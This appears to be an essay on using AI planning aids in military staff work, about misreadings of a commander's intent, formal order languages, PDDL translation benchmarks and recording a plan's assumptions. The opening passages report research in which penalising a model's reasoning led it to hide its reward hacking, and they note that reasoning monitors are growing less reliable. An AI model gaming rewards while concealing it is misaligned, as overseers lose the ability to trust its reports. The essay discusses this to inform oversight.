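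Training models to write better reasoning can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task. Open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

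The model kept taking shortcuts. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the run. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who counted mentions would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

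The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't estimate how the released Gemini behaves. Still, the mechanism should worry anyone who buys a planning aid. Suppose officers rate an aid's drafts during its development, and they mark down any rationale containing the words "assuming the ford is passable". The easiest way for training to improve the ratings is to make the aid omit those words while its plans still rely on the ford. A vendor with good intentions could end up with an aid that makes just as many assumptions but states fewer of them in its rationales.

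### What a rationale is still good for

A rationale can still be useful. METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that people draw too strong a conclusion from the hint experiments. It suggests treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad for difficult work than as an account of how the model reached its answer. Its own experiments suggested that the scratchpad may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* likewise found that an AI monitor that could read a model's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

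A rationale can therefore expose a misreading, but the staff learns much less from one that contains nothing alarming. If the aid writes "keep all civilians off the bridge so that it survives", the staff has found a misreading, or at least a question for the commander. If the rationale leaves out something that influenced the plan, the plan may still be good, and the model isn't necessarily hiding anything.

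Monitoring an AI model may be becoming a less reliable way to catch a misreading. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, describes the ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

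Looking inside the model isn't yet a substitute for editing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents a model's transcript and asked them to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Making the edit and rerunning the model gives a direct answer. One model misdescribed a small function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the function's parameters.

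### Should a commander follow a plan nobody can explain?

Hill and Blair (2025) would say that demanding explanations is a mistake. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill, who holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, argue that an AI's best plans will often be the ones that commanders find hardest to follow. Their example is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought this reckless and predicted defeat, but he obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

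Hill and Blair's modern example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair conclude that the more creative a machine's plan is, the harder it will be to understand. An explanation simple enough for a commander may then be a comforting fiction. Explanations also take time. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study in which leaders in a simulated Taiwan crisis slowed down to question an AI's logic.

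One proposal is to give the same problem to several independently developed AIs and act only on plans that the AIs agree on. If they disagree, a human steps in. This is modeled on field artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations match.

Hill and Blair are right that explanations can mislead, as the hint experiments confirm, but Vicksburg is a weaker precedent than it looks. Sherman objected to Grant's method, but he understood the plan well enough to say what he thought was wrong with it, and both men knew that the aim was to take the city. More importantly, Grant was both planner and commander, so he couldn't misread the commander's intent. With a planning aid, the commander has the intent and the machine makes the plan, so the machine can misread the intent. Hill and Blair also note that Sherman "knew and trusted his superior", and few staffs have that kind of history with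 an aid. Baffling plans that worked are also easier to remember than those that failed.

AlphaGo's Move 37 has a similar limitation as an example. The rules of Go define winning, so AlphaGo could choose a strange move but couldn't be mistaken about what its operators wanted. An AI planner can misread an order to secure a bridge because no such rule defines what counts as success.

Cross-checking several AIs would catch some misreadings. If one aid's plan closes the bridge and another's keeps a lane open, the staff learns that "secure" is ambiguous. But models that learned from similar text may share the same default, in which case all their plans will close the bridge. Two artillery crews will also agree if they calculate correctly from the same wrong map reference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates validation from verification, and agreement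 between AIs mainly helps with verification.

An officer can reject the closed-bridge plan without knowing how the aid produced it, because the plan leaves 600 people on the near bank. Critics of opaque AI can also overstate their case, then. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability can't come at the expense of scrutability, and that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Applied to planning, the argument would be that nobody can check an unexplained plan against its purpose, which is too strong as a general claim.

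The check gets harder when a plan's effects are not obvious from its steps, or when events overtake the plan. A staff that doesn't know why a company is at the ford can't tell whether the company should stay there once the river rises. To decide, the staff needs to know the company's purpose and the conditions the plan depends on, but it doesn't need a full account of the aid's computation.

Suppose the aid proposes moving most of the battalion 5 km south of the bridge at midnight, for reasons nobody on the staff can follow. The plan might be a brilliant deception. Even without understanding why it would work, the commander can ask whether 600 people still cross by 06:00, who guards the bridge in the meantime, and what has to be true of the enemy for the plan to succeed. If the aid can't answer in a form the staff can check, the commander has no good reason to think the plan is brilliant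 rather than mistaken.

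## Can the aid show what it understood by restating the intent?

A staff can have an aid restate the commander's intent before it plans, much as a subordinate does in a backbrief. Human backbriefs left many misreadings in place, but an aid's could be better in that it can display the actual goal the software is about to plan for. In a human backbrief, a battalion commander hears only what a company commander chooses to say.

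In *How a machine can understand the command intent* (2025), Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues built a tool that takes a commander's intent, written in ordinary sentences, and shows the commander what it has understood. The tool also turns the intent into a score for judging plans. The researchers had in mind future systems that would test a wide range of COAs in a simulated war game. Such a system needs a definition of a good outcome, and programmers have had to code that by hand, which takes valuable time.

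### From a written intent to a score

The tool first analyses the commander's language and grammar to find the relevant information. Grammar matters because a list of keywords doesn't show how they relate. In "secure the bridge so that 600 evacuees can cross", the words "so that" make the crossing the reason for the task. The keywords "secure", "bridge" and "evacuees" alone don't show whether the task is to help the evacuees cross or to keep them off the bridge.

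The next step is the backbrief, a visual representation of the intent that the commander can compare with what he or she meant. Some errors would be easy to see in a picture. If a sketch of the bridge showed guards on both banks but no arrow for the evacuees, most commanders would ask where the evacuees were. A picture is worse at showing priorities, such as how much risk to the bridge the commander would accept to get people across.

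The last step is a computable measure of effectiveness, a number that software can calculate from the result of a simulated battle, much like the earlier score for the bridge. Schadd and colleagues call this a first step toward connecting command intent with machine learning. A misreading does the most damage at this step because the planner optimizes for the measure and doesn't use the picture. If the two differ, the commander may approve a correct picture but get a plan that pursues a different goal.

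Schadd and colleagues also proposed a quantitative metric for how well a machine has understood an intent. Such a metric is hard to design because simply counting elements can give a high score to a tool that missed an essential one. Suppose the correct reading of the bridge order has five elements: the battalion does the job, the bridge stays intact, troops hold both banks, the deadline is 06:00, and the evacuees get across. A tool that found only the first four would score 80%, but its planner would close the bridge to the evacuees.

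Any metric also needs a reliable record of the right answer. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a paper on AI planning for spacecraft rendezvous, describes one way to get it. The researchers wrote the mission specifications first and produced the operators' commands from them, without using a language model for either, so they knew exactly what each command meant. The drawback for military use is that commanders leave part of their intent unsaid, whereas these commands came from complete specifications. The method therefore tests how well a machine interprets explicit intent, but probably reveals little about how well it interprets implicit intent.

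The Dutch researchers tested their results qualitatively with platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood, and they appreciated the feedback. This suggests officers might be willing to use such a tool, but it is weak evidence that they would catch a misreading, since someone who expects little from a machine may be impressed by one that misses the purpose. A more direct test would be to plant errors in the backbrief, for example by deleting the evacuees, and count how many commanders noticed. Brigade intents would also be a harder test than platoon intents, since a platoon has only a few dozen soldiers.

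### Writing the order for a machine

An older approach is to make the order unambiguous before any machine reads it. The US Army's modeling and simulation office started work on Battle Management Language (BML) to let command systems and simulations exchange orders. According to *Developing a Coalition Battle Management Language to facilitate Interoperability*, the initiative published a standard in 1999 that sorted doctrinal terms under who, what, when, where and why. The aim was a standard representation of a "digitized commander's intent".

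Researchers later gave BML a formal grammar, which fixes the slots that each kind of order must have and what can go in them. In English, "secure the bridge with the engineers" could mean that the engineers do the securing or that they are already at the bridge. A grammar with separate slots for the unit that acts and the thing it acts on rules out one of these readings. Here is a simplified version of the bridge order in this style:

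| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Brigade |
| Who carries it out | Battalion |
| What | Secure |
| Where | Bridge |
| When | Complete by 06:00 |
| Why | Enable evacuees to cross |

Software can read this table without guessing at the grammar, but whoever fills it in has to interpret the order. The original order was to secure the bridge "so that 600 evacuees can cross by 06:00", which makes 06:00 the deadline for the crossing. The table is more precise than the English order, but it wrongly makes 06:00 the deadline for securing the bridge. A battalion that took the bridge at 05:55 would satisfy the table even with 600 people still waiting to cross.

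The last row contains the purpose, but only as a label. A simulation may have detailed rules for what "secure" does to a bridge but none for what "enable evacuees to cross" requires. It can then accept the order, ignore the last row and run without an error. The doctrinal definition of "secure" still permits closing the bridge. BML can ensure that everyone uses the same definition, but the commander may have meant something else by the word.

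The table leaves out the commander's broader purpose of having no civilians on the near bank by morning. A fuller version could include this as an end state, and BML's developers did try to represent intent as well as tasks. Implicit intent is harder to represent, because no form could have a slot for every unacceptable method. A machine that can't plan for itself also needs each action broken down into tasks it can execute directly, and an order that detailed leaves little of the freedom that an intent statement is supposed to give.

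Language models have revived interest in plain-language orders, along with some of the old objections to such orders. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone (2026) argues that natural language is the crucial bottleneck for the safety and reliability of these models. People often misunderstand each other when they use it, so armies standardise their English and train soldiers in the standard form. Freestone thinks some of the same measures would make language models safer, but that even a model as reliable as human communication would be unsuited to high-stakes tasks.

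That last conclusion seems too strong when the staff still makes the decision, since commanders already give people high-stakes orders in natural language. Freestone also lists summarising and translating as relatively safe uses, but that is roughly what an aid does when it turns an order into a goal. If the aid gets the goal wrong, every later step of the planning is wrong too, so translation is a high-stakes task here.

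A short form might provide some of BML's benefit with less effort. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026) compared plain prompts with prompts that divided a request into set fields. Plain prompts averaged 4.46 for how well the output matched the user's goal. Prompts using three different sets of fields averaged between 4.93 and 4.98, so using fields mattered more than which set was used. Scores this close to the top of the scale can't show which fields matter most. For a planning aid, the safest choice is probably to include a field for the purpose and check that the planner uses it.

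### Translating an order into a goal

A language model can also translate the commander's text into a formal problem that a symbolic planner then solves. The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One PDDL file lists the possible actions, and a second gives the objects, starting facts and goal of a particular problem. In most of this research, people supply the first file and the model writes the second.

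The model's output can fail at three levels. For the bridge they would look like this:

- It doesn't parse. A bracket is missing, and the planner can't read the file.
- It parses, but no plan can solve it. The goal requires the evacuees to be on the far bank and the bridge to stay closed all night, and the file contains no other way across.
- It has a solution but means the wrong thing. The goal requires an intact bridge and troops on both banks, and leaves out the evacuees.

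Software finds the first two failures automatically. The third produces a valid plan with no error message, so someone has to compare the goal with what the commander meant.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how common the third failure was. Its benchmark has 145,918 pairs of text and PDDL about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Two PDDL files can express the same problem in different ways, so the researchers converted each file into a graph of objects and facts, added facts the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched. Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. A staff that trusted every problem the planner could solve would have been wrong about almost three quarters of them.

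Not all of those errors were misunderstandings. The models kept adding object types that the supplied rules didn't use, apparently because similar examples in their training data had them, and accuracy was much higher when the researchers ignored this mistake. The same tendency to fill in defaults could make an aid close a bridge, but here the models may have fully understood the goal.

The 24.8% figure is now mostly of historical interest. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, giving them up to three attempts at each problem. After each attempt, software checked the format, ran a planner and validated the plan, and a language model critic compared the generated problem with the original text. The models attempted sets of about 60 problems, once with a worked example in the prompt and once without.

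| Model | Problems | Passed the checks | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Planetarium | 50–58% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planetarium | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Planetarium | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | With times or quantities | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | With times or quantities | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With times or quantities | 93–100% | 22–25% |

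The best models have essentially solved the simple problems. The alarming results in the lower half of the table are harder to interpret because those problems, which resemble the bridge order with its deadline and 600 people to count, were scored with a stricter test. On the Planetarium problems, a translation passed if it meant the same as the reference. On the others, Rosa and colleagues could only check whether it had the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise as the reference, apart from differences in names. A good translation could fail that check, so the true error rate on those problems could be anywhere from very low to very high, and a staff that saw only the "passed" column wouldn't know which.

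Rosa and colleagues suggest that future work use a better test and check whether a plan for the model's version also solves the reference version. This would ignore harmless differences in wording and catch the ones that matter. The closed-bridge plan solves the aid's version of the problem but fails when the goal includes the evacuees.

Both halves of the table probably overstate how well the models would understand a commander's intent. Rosa and colleagues note that much of the benchmark text is formal and close to the structure that PDDL requires. "Block 1 is on block 2" names the objects and the relation between them, while "Get these people out before it gets ugly" leaves the model to work out both.

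The AI critic was not much help. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. It rejected eight faithful translations and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones. This is a small sample. The critic was also GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, so newer critics may well do better. Still, a staff would be unwise to let a second model approve the first one's reading of an order before testing how often the second model misses errors.

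### What makes a restatement informative

An aid that repeats the commander's words shows little about what it understood. It can write "secure the bridge so that 600 evacuees can cross" while its planner works from a goal that omits the evacuees. One way to test understanding is to change the wording and see whether the goal changes. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) defines understanding roughly as responding identically to prompts with the same intent and differently to prompts with different intents. The paper concedes that this standard may be too demanding, and it is for prose, since two good answers often differ in wording.

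Checking a restatement is more practical when the aid expresses the intent as formal goals. A staff could give the aid the bridge order in two phrasings, and then a third order to secure the bridge "so that the enemy cannot use it". The first two should produce equivalent goals, and the third should produce a different one. If all three goals are the same, the aid has ignored the purpose, even if it can restate that purpose fluently.

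Restating the intent in different terms can expose an error that is hard to see in the original. In the earlier scoring example, an intact bridge was worth 100 points and each evacuee 0.01. Few officers would see anything wrong with those numbers, but restating them as "keeping the bridge is worth as much as getting 10,000 people across" would get an immediate reaction. Raising the evacuee weight just enough to make the optimiser open the bridge still leaves the bridge valued at about 7,500 people, so a commander who sees the exchange rate might object even when the plan looks right.

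Priorities of this kind seem to help people too. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements giving priorities for choosing among them, such as risk and cost. The statements with explicit priorities led to more agreement about what the commander wanted and to better adaptation. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, likewise represents an operator's intent as a ranked set of goals with a list of constraints. An officer can at least read and reorder such a ranking. Schneider criticises earlier assistants for military crews because their model of the operator's intent was opaque and therefore difficult to correct when it was wrong.

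The restatement should also say what would count as failure and list the outcomes the plan permits. "The mission succeeds if the bridge is intact and we hold both banks at 06:00" sounds reasonable. "The mission still succeeds if nobody crosses" describes the same goal, but it is much easier to object to because it names an outcome the commander would hate. Commanders rarely write down what they don't want, so nobody may have considered such outcomes before the aid lists them.

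A restatement helps only if it comes from the representation that the planner then uses. If a language model reads the order twice, once to write a backbrief and once to write the goal, the backbrief can be right and the goal wrong. Having the model describe the goal afterwards can also fail, because a model that still has the order in its input may mention the evacuees even if the goal omits them. Fixed templates avoid this because they use only what is in the goal, though the prose is stilted. Templates have already been used to turn PDDL back into English, in work on another of Rosa and colleagues' benchmarks.

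For the same reason, the aid should leave a field blank if the commander didn't specify it. The parser in *OrbitTAMP* fills in only part of the mission specification, because later planning stages keep whatever it has entered. A commander who reads "civilian access to the bridge: not specified" in a backbrief will ask about it, but may not question "closed" if the aid has filled that in.

*Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) connects the restatement more closely to the planner. Its system turns a player's strategy in the board game Risk into pairs. Each pair has an intent in plain words, such as reinforcing a border to deter an enemy, and a constraint that software can enforce, such as placing five troops on a certain territory. The planner discards moves that violate the constraint before it explores them. With GPT-5.2, the measured distance between the system's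 troop placements and those of human players was 0.54, compared with 0.79 for the same kind of search without the pairs. Asking the model directly for placements gave 0.58, so most of that gain reflects a weak baseline.

The pairs are useful for validation because an officer can compare the two halves and spot obvious contradictions, such as "Let the evacuees cross" next to "no civilians on the span." Participants in a user study rated the system as more transparent and closer to their strategies, but those ratings don't measure whether they could find its mistakes. If an aid is only a language model, staff can paste an approved restatement into its instructions, which will probably influence the plan but can't guarantee that the plan follows it.

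Even an accurate restatement depends on someone reading it well. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formal rules for a team in a game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. This is very close to asking whether every plan that satisfies the bridge goal gets the evacuees across. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%.

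People did much better on valid rules than on rules that allowed a loss, because they tended to approve what they saw. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Presenting the rules as line-by-line English or decision trees instead of formulas made no significant difference to accuracy.

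Participants earned money for each correct answer, so they had a reason to try. Officers who know the ground may do better, but the result counts against the idea that an aid only has to show its goal in readable form. The English versions in this experiment were literal translations of the formulas, so readers still had to work out what the rules allowed. An aid could help by showing three or four very different plans that all satisfy its stated goal. In the bridge example, one of these plans would probably leave everyone on the near bank. An officer would then only have to recognise a bad outcome, which is easier than deducing it from a list of conditions.

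The Modern War Institute describes a brigade staff that used AI tools to extract tasks and other factors from orders. The staff sent its subordinate battalions a complete warning order, which gives units early notice of a mission, within an hour of receiving its own. People still had to validate the essential tasks, and the operations officer went into the mission analysis brief with a working draft. This saved time, but an officer who starts from the aid's draft may end up checking the aid's reading against itself. A commander can avoid this by writing down two or three outcomes that would count as failure before looking at the restatement, as the battalion commanders in Shattuck and Woods' study recorded their expected responses first. For the bridge, "people still on the near bank at 06:00" would be enough.

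## How can a plan's assumptions be recorded and checked?

A plan's assumptions need a separate record because the aid's restatement of the commander's intent covers only what the plan is for. A commander can approve every line of the restatement and still get a plan that sends a company to a ford nobody has looked at, on the assumption that the company can cross there.

A staff can start by testing each assumption for likelihood and necessity, the two tests in the US Army's staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*. Joint doctrine, which applies to all the US services, similarly calls for assumptions that are "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue" (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*).

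In a dry summer the ford is probably passable, but planning doesn't depend on that assumption, because the company could walk over the bridge before the evacuees do. Asking whether a plan needs an assumption is an easy way to get rid of one. Here, planners can drop the assumption without knowing how deep the river is.

The Army also warns that a plan with too many assumptions is more likely to be invalid. If a plan rests on five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 59%. With ten such assumptions, it is 35%, even though each would count as "likely to be true" on its own.

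### Questions for reconnaissance

If a staff can't drop an assumption from its plan, it can send someone to check it. Army staffs turn gaps in their knowledge into information requirements. The commander picks the critical ones, typically ten or fewer, and the staff plans who will find the answers. Marshall (2011) argues in *The Joker Is Wild* that the critical requirements should be the information needed to confirm or refute assumptions, because every decision a commander expects to make rests on at least one.

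For the ford, the question might be whether the water is less than 80 cm deep at midnight. The question needs a patrol to answer it, a deadline (when the company has to set off), and a decision that depends on the answer (whether the company takes the bridge instead). An aid could draft such questions itself. If it can't attach a deadline and a decision to an assumption, the assumption is probably too vague to check, as "conditions remain favorable" would be.

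The Army also expects planners to prepare a branch, or alternative plan, in case any key assumption fails. Marshall gives Germany's Schlieffen Plan in the First World War as an example of a plan without a branch. It assumed that Britain would stay out of the war and that France would fall in six weeks.

Patrols are scarce, so a staff has to choose which assumptions to check. Marshall, a retired brigadier general, complained that doctrine demanded valid assumptions but gave no method for judging validity. He proposed a matrix that rates each assumption on how probable it is, how critical, how risky, how sensitive to small changes, how soon the staff needs the answer, and how much of the answer it already has. The ratings are still judgments, but they let a staff rank its assumptions, for example by putting one about a ford above one about next week's weather.

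Assumptions can also get lost between headquarters. Marine Corps University teaches that they belong in operation plans but not in operation orders, because during execution they become risks. A battalion's planning aid that is given only the brigade's order may therefore lack the brigade's assumptions, unless somebody asks for them and gives them to the aid. The university also recommends sending assumptions upward, so that the higher commander knows what risks a subordinate is accepting.

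### Load-bearing assumptions

RAND, an American research institute, worked out a fuller method for the Army's long-range planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) counts an assumption as important if negating it would significantly change the plan. The Army puts a lot of effort into preparing to fight alongside other nations, but the assumption that it would do so did not count as important, because the Army's operations would have been the same if it fought alone.

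Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* calls such assumptions load-bearing. An assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could overturn it, and the ones to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The assumption that the bridge can carry people on foot is load-bearing but not very vulnerable. The figure of 600 evacuees is vulnerable, but a plan with some slack would still work with 630. The assumption that the company can use the ford is both, because the aid's plan includes no other way across for the company and one night of rain could close the ford.

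Dewar's method attaches up to three things to an assumption like this:

- A signpost is a warning sign that the assumption is failing. For the ford, it could be the river passing a mark on a post.
- A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, such as fixing a rope across the ford.
- A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as reserving twenty minutes on the bridge for the company.

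The hard part is finding assumptions that nobody wrote down. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for statements in the plan that reflect a real choice, then asking what would have to be true for that choice to be right. "Cross at the ford" is a choice because there is also a bridge. It is the right choice only if three assumptions hold: the water is low, the 3 km march fits the schedule, and the enemy isn't watching the ford.

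When the RAND team did this with a draft of future Army doctrine, they and its writers agreed on 23 assumptions. The document stated 15 of them and left eight implicit. Dewar and colleagues later reviewed a sample of the 23 and thought that arguably only the implicit ones met their own definition of important. If that held more widely, a staff that checked only the stated assumptions would spend most of its time on unimportant ones.

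There is little hard evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Dewar's book offers cases instead, including a manufacturer that assumed in its late-2000 plans that the economic boom would continue. He reports that a typical application finds one or two hidden assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, which is encouraging, although he is describing his own method.

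The RAND team was also looking as far as 30 years ahead and could interview the people who had written the doctrine. A battalion staff with ninety minutes could probably apply the negation test and identify a few signposts.

### The Strategy Development Assistant

Software can do some of the record-keeping. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, by Russ and Valente, describes the Strategy Development Assistant, a tool that helped staff break down the broad objectives of an air campaign into smaller ones. Russ and Valente built it in the late 1990s at the Information Sciences Institute in California for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

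A planner selected an objective, and the assistant searched a library of templates for ways to divide it into sub-objectives. The planner picked one, and the assistant listed the sub-objectives with the assumption behind each. In Russ and Valente's example, the assistant recommended defending friendly sea lanes because the enemy could damage them. It left out defending them against attack by sea, because the enemy had no naval forces in range. It checked such assumptions against databases about the current situation.

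A planner who disagreed with a recommendation could change an assumption behind it, for instance by entering that enemy ships were in range after all, and the assistant would update every recommendation that followed from that assumption. The planner could also override a recommendation directly by ticking or unticking the sub-objective. Russ and Valente preferred the first option because it captured the reason for the change. An override recorded only the planner's choice, so the assistant had no assumption to monitor.

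The screen also showed whether the planner or the software had made each decision. In automatic mode, the tick followed the recommendation. When a planner clicked it, the setting switched to manual and the software could no longer change the choice. The recommendation stayed visible next to it, so anyone reviewing the plan could see where the planner's choice differed from the recommendation. This would be useful in a modern aid, since an officer who inherits a plan often can't tell which parts a colleague chose and which parts the colleague left alone.

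The assistant kept the assumptions after the planner had finished. If new information undermined one, it could recommend removing a sub-objective or adding one that the planner had left out. The reasons for omissions are easy to overlook when recording assumptions, but if the record covered only the tasks in the plan, the assistant would have no assumption to flag when enemy ships later came into range.

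Russ and Valente report no user study or other evaluation, and there doesn't seem to be a later one, so it's unclear whether planners read the assumptions, corrected the false ones or acted on the warnings. The assumptions came from templates based on one expert's theory of air warfare, so the assistant could show only the assumptions those templates contained.

### Flagging the tasks that depend on the ford

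The bookkeeping behind such warnings is simple. Let *J*(*t*) be the set of assumptions that justify task *t*.

1. When somebody adds a task to the plan, the software stores *J*(*t*) with it.
2. When an assumption *a* changes, the software searches the plan and flags every task for which *J*(*t*) contains *a*.
3. The staff, or the aid, reviews each flagged task and keeps, changes or removes it.
4. If the review changes other assumptions, the software repeats the search for those.

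Suppose the aid has corrected its goal and now lets the evacuees use the bridge, but still sends a company to the ford. The plan has eight tasks:

| Task | Assumptions stored with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Search the span for explosives | Engineers arrive by 00:30 |
| 2. Guard the near bank | Enemy stays beyond the town until 06:00 |
| 3. Send a company across the ford | Ford is passable |
| 4. Hold the far bank | Ford is passable; far bank is unoccupied |
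| 5. Gather the evacuees at the near end | Road from the town is open |
| 6. Carry those who cannot walk | No more than 40 people need carrying |
| 7. Move the evacuees across the bridge | Crossing takes less than three hours |
| 8. Receive the evacuees on the far bank | Ford is passable |

At 23:00 a patrol reports that the river is chest-deep. The software flags tasks 3, 4 and 8, and the staff can leave the other five alone for now. The staff could repair the plan by sending the company over the bridge ahead of the evacuees, but the company would have to wait until the engineers had searched the span. All three tasks would then depend on the engineers arriving by 00:30, and a late arrival would affect four tasks instead of one. Dewar warns that a plan made to deal with one uncertainty can introduce others in this way.

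Task 7 also depends on the ford, because few commanders would send 600 civilians across a bridge when nobody holds the far end. Nobody recorded that link, so the software doesn't flag the task. Staff who trusted the flags could fix the three flagged tasks and still start the crossing on time with no troops on the other side.

### Getting a language model to list its assumptions

A language model that drafts a plan as prose produces no record like this unless its designers make it do so. COA-GPT, an experimental system that drafts courses of action, has no field for assumptions in its output.

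A missing constraint can be particularly hard to spot without a record. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. The tests used five models with four sets of supporting software, 20,160 runs in all. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, which a user would notice. When a constraint was unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

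The second figure partly reflects the study's design, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against restrictions that some versions of the task never mentioned. The pattern still matters for planning. If the brigade has forbidden the battalion to go north of a certain line and the aid never sees that restriction, the aid can produce a complete and tidy plan that puts a company at a ford north of it. An agent that doesn't know about a restriction has little reason to ask about it, and Huang and colleagues estimate that answers to the questions the agents did ask could rescue unfinished work but would leave most of the constraint violations in place.

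Models can sometimes infer what a user left out. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Newer models have replaced it, but progress on this skill may be uneven, since GPT-5 did better than the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The alternative is to let the model make assumptions but require it to list them. Wu (2026) did this for computer code in *AssumptionMiner*. Wu defines an assumption as implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but produced meaningfully different code. The assumption that the ford is passable fits this definition if "code" is replaced with "plan".

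Wu's software gives a model the original request and the finished code, and prompts it to list every decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. The model returns a record for each assumption, including a description, a rationale, the alternatives and a severity rating. The software then links each record to the lines of code it governs. This avoids some of the trouble with stated reasoning, because anyone can check whether the code behaves as described without relying on the model's account of how it arrived at the code.

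Wu tested this on 180 short programs, which averaged 11 lines and contained 676 known assumptions, or nearly four each. The scores below are F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of real assumptions that a method found with the share of its findings that were real. Lenient scoring counted a finding if it was the right kind of assumption, such as one about error handling, while strict scoring required the same decision.

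| Method | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the comments in the code | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Both models combined | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The strict column is the relevant one for a staff, because an entry like "the plan assumes something about terrain" is too vague to show them that they need to send a patrol to the ford. The combined models had a strict score of 0.66, so about 450 of the 689 assumptions they listed were correct. The other third matched nothing in the reference, and the models also missed about a third of the known assumptions. Some errors were inventions. One model reported that login tokens expired after an hour, when the code had no expiry. The equivalent in a plan would be an entry saying that a patrol will scout the ford when no task sends one.

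*HiddenLens* (2026) found similar performance on written software requirements. Its best version scored 0.79, compared with 0.62 for a plain prompt and 0.46 for a keyword search. Wu's models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better on both tests. There don't seem to be any published detection rates for military plans, which are longer than Wu's programs and depend more on facts outside the text.

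Finding an assumption is also easier than linking it to the right part of the product. Wu's best method picked out roughly the right lines 64% of the time on 109 assumptions that two developers had checked. If the rate were similar for a plan, many tasks would, like task 7, depend on something without any record of it.

Wu's software can also rewrite only the lines linked to an assumption that the user has changed. This kept the edits small, but only 83% of the revised programs would compile (be accepted by the computer as valid code), compared with 100% when a model revised or rewrote the whole program. Most of the failures occurred because a change for one assumption broke code linked to another. Changes to a plan can conflict in the same way, as when sending the company over the bridge takes time away from the evacuees. No compiler will catch such conflicts in a plan, so after changing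 the flagged tasks a staff should recheck the rest of it too.

### What the list leaves out

The main objection to all of these methods is that a list contains only the assumptions somebody noticed. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can't know when they have found them all. Detection rates can't show whether a list is complete, because they are measured against a reference list that may itself be incomplete. GPT-4o wrote Wu's reference list, and the developers checked only about a sixth of it. If GPT-4o overlooked an assumption, others who overlook it aren't counted as missing it. A long, neat list may also do harm if it persuades a commander that the staff has thought of everything.

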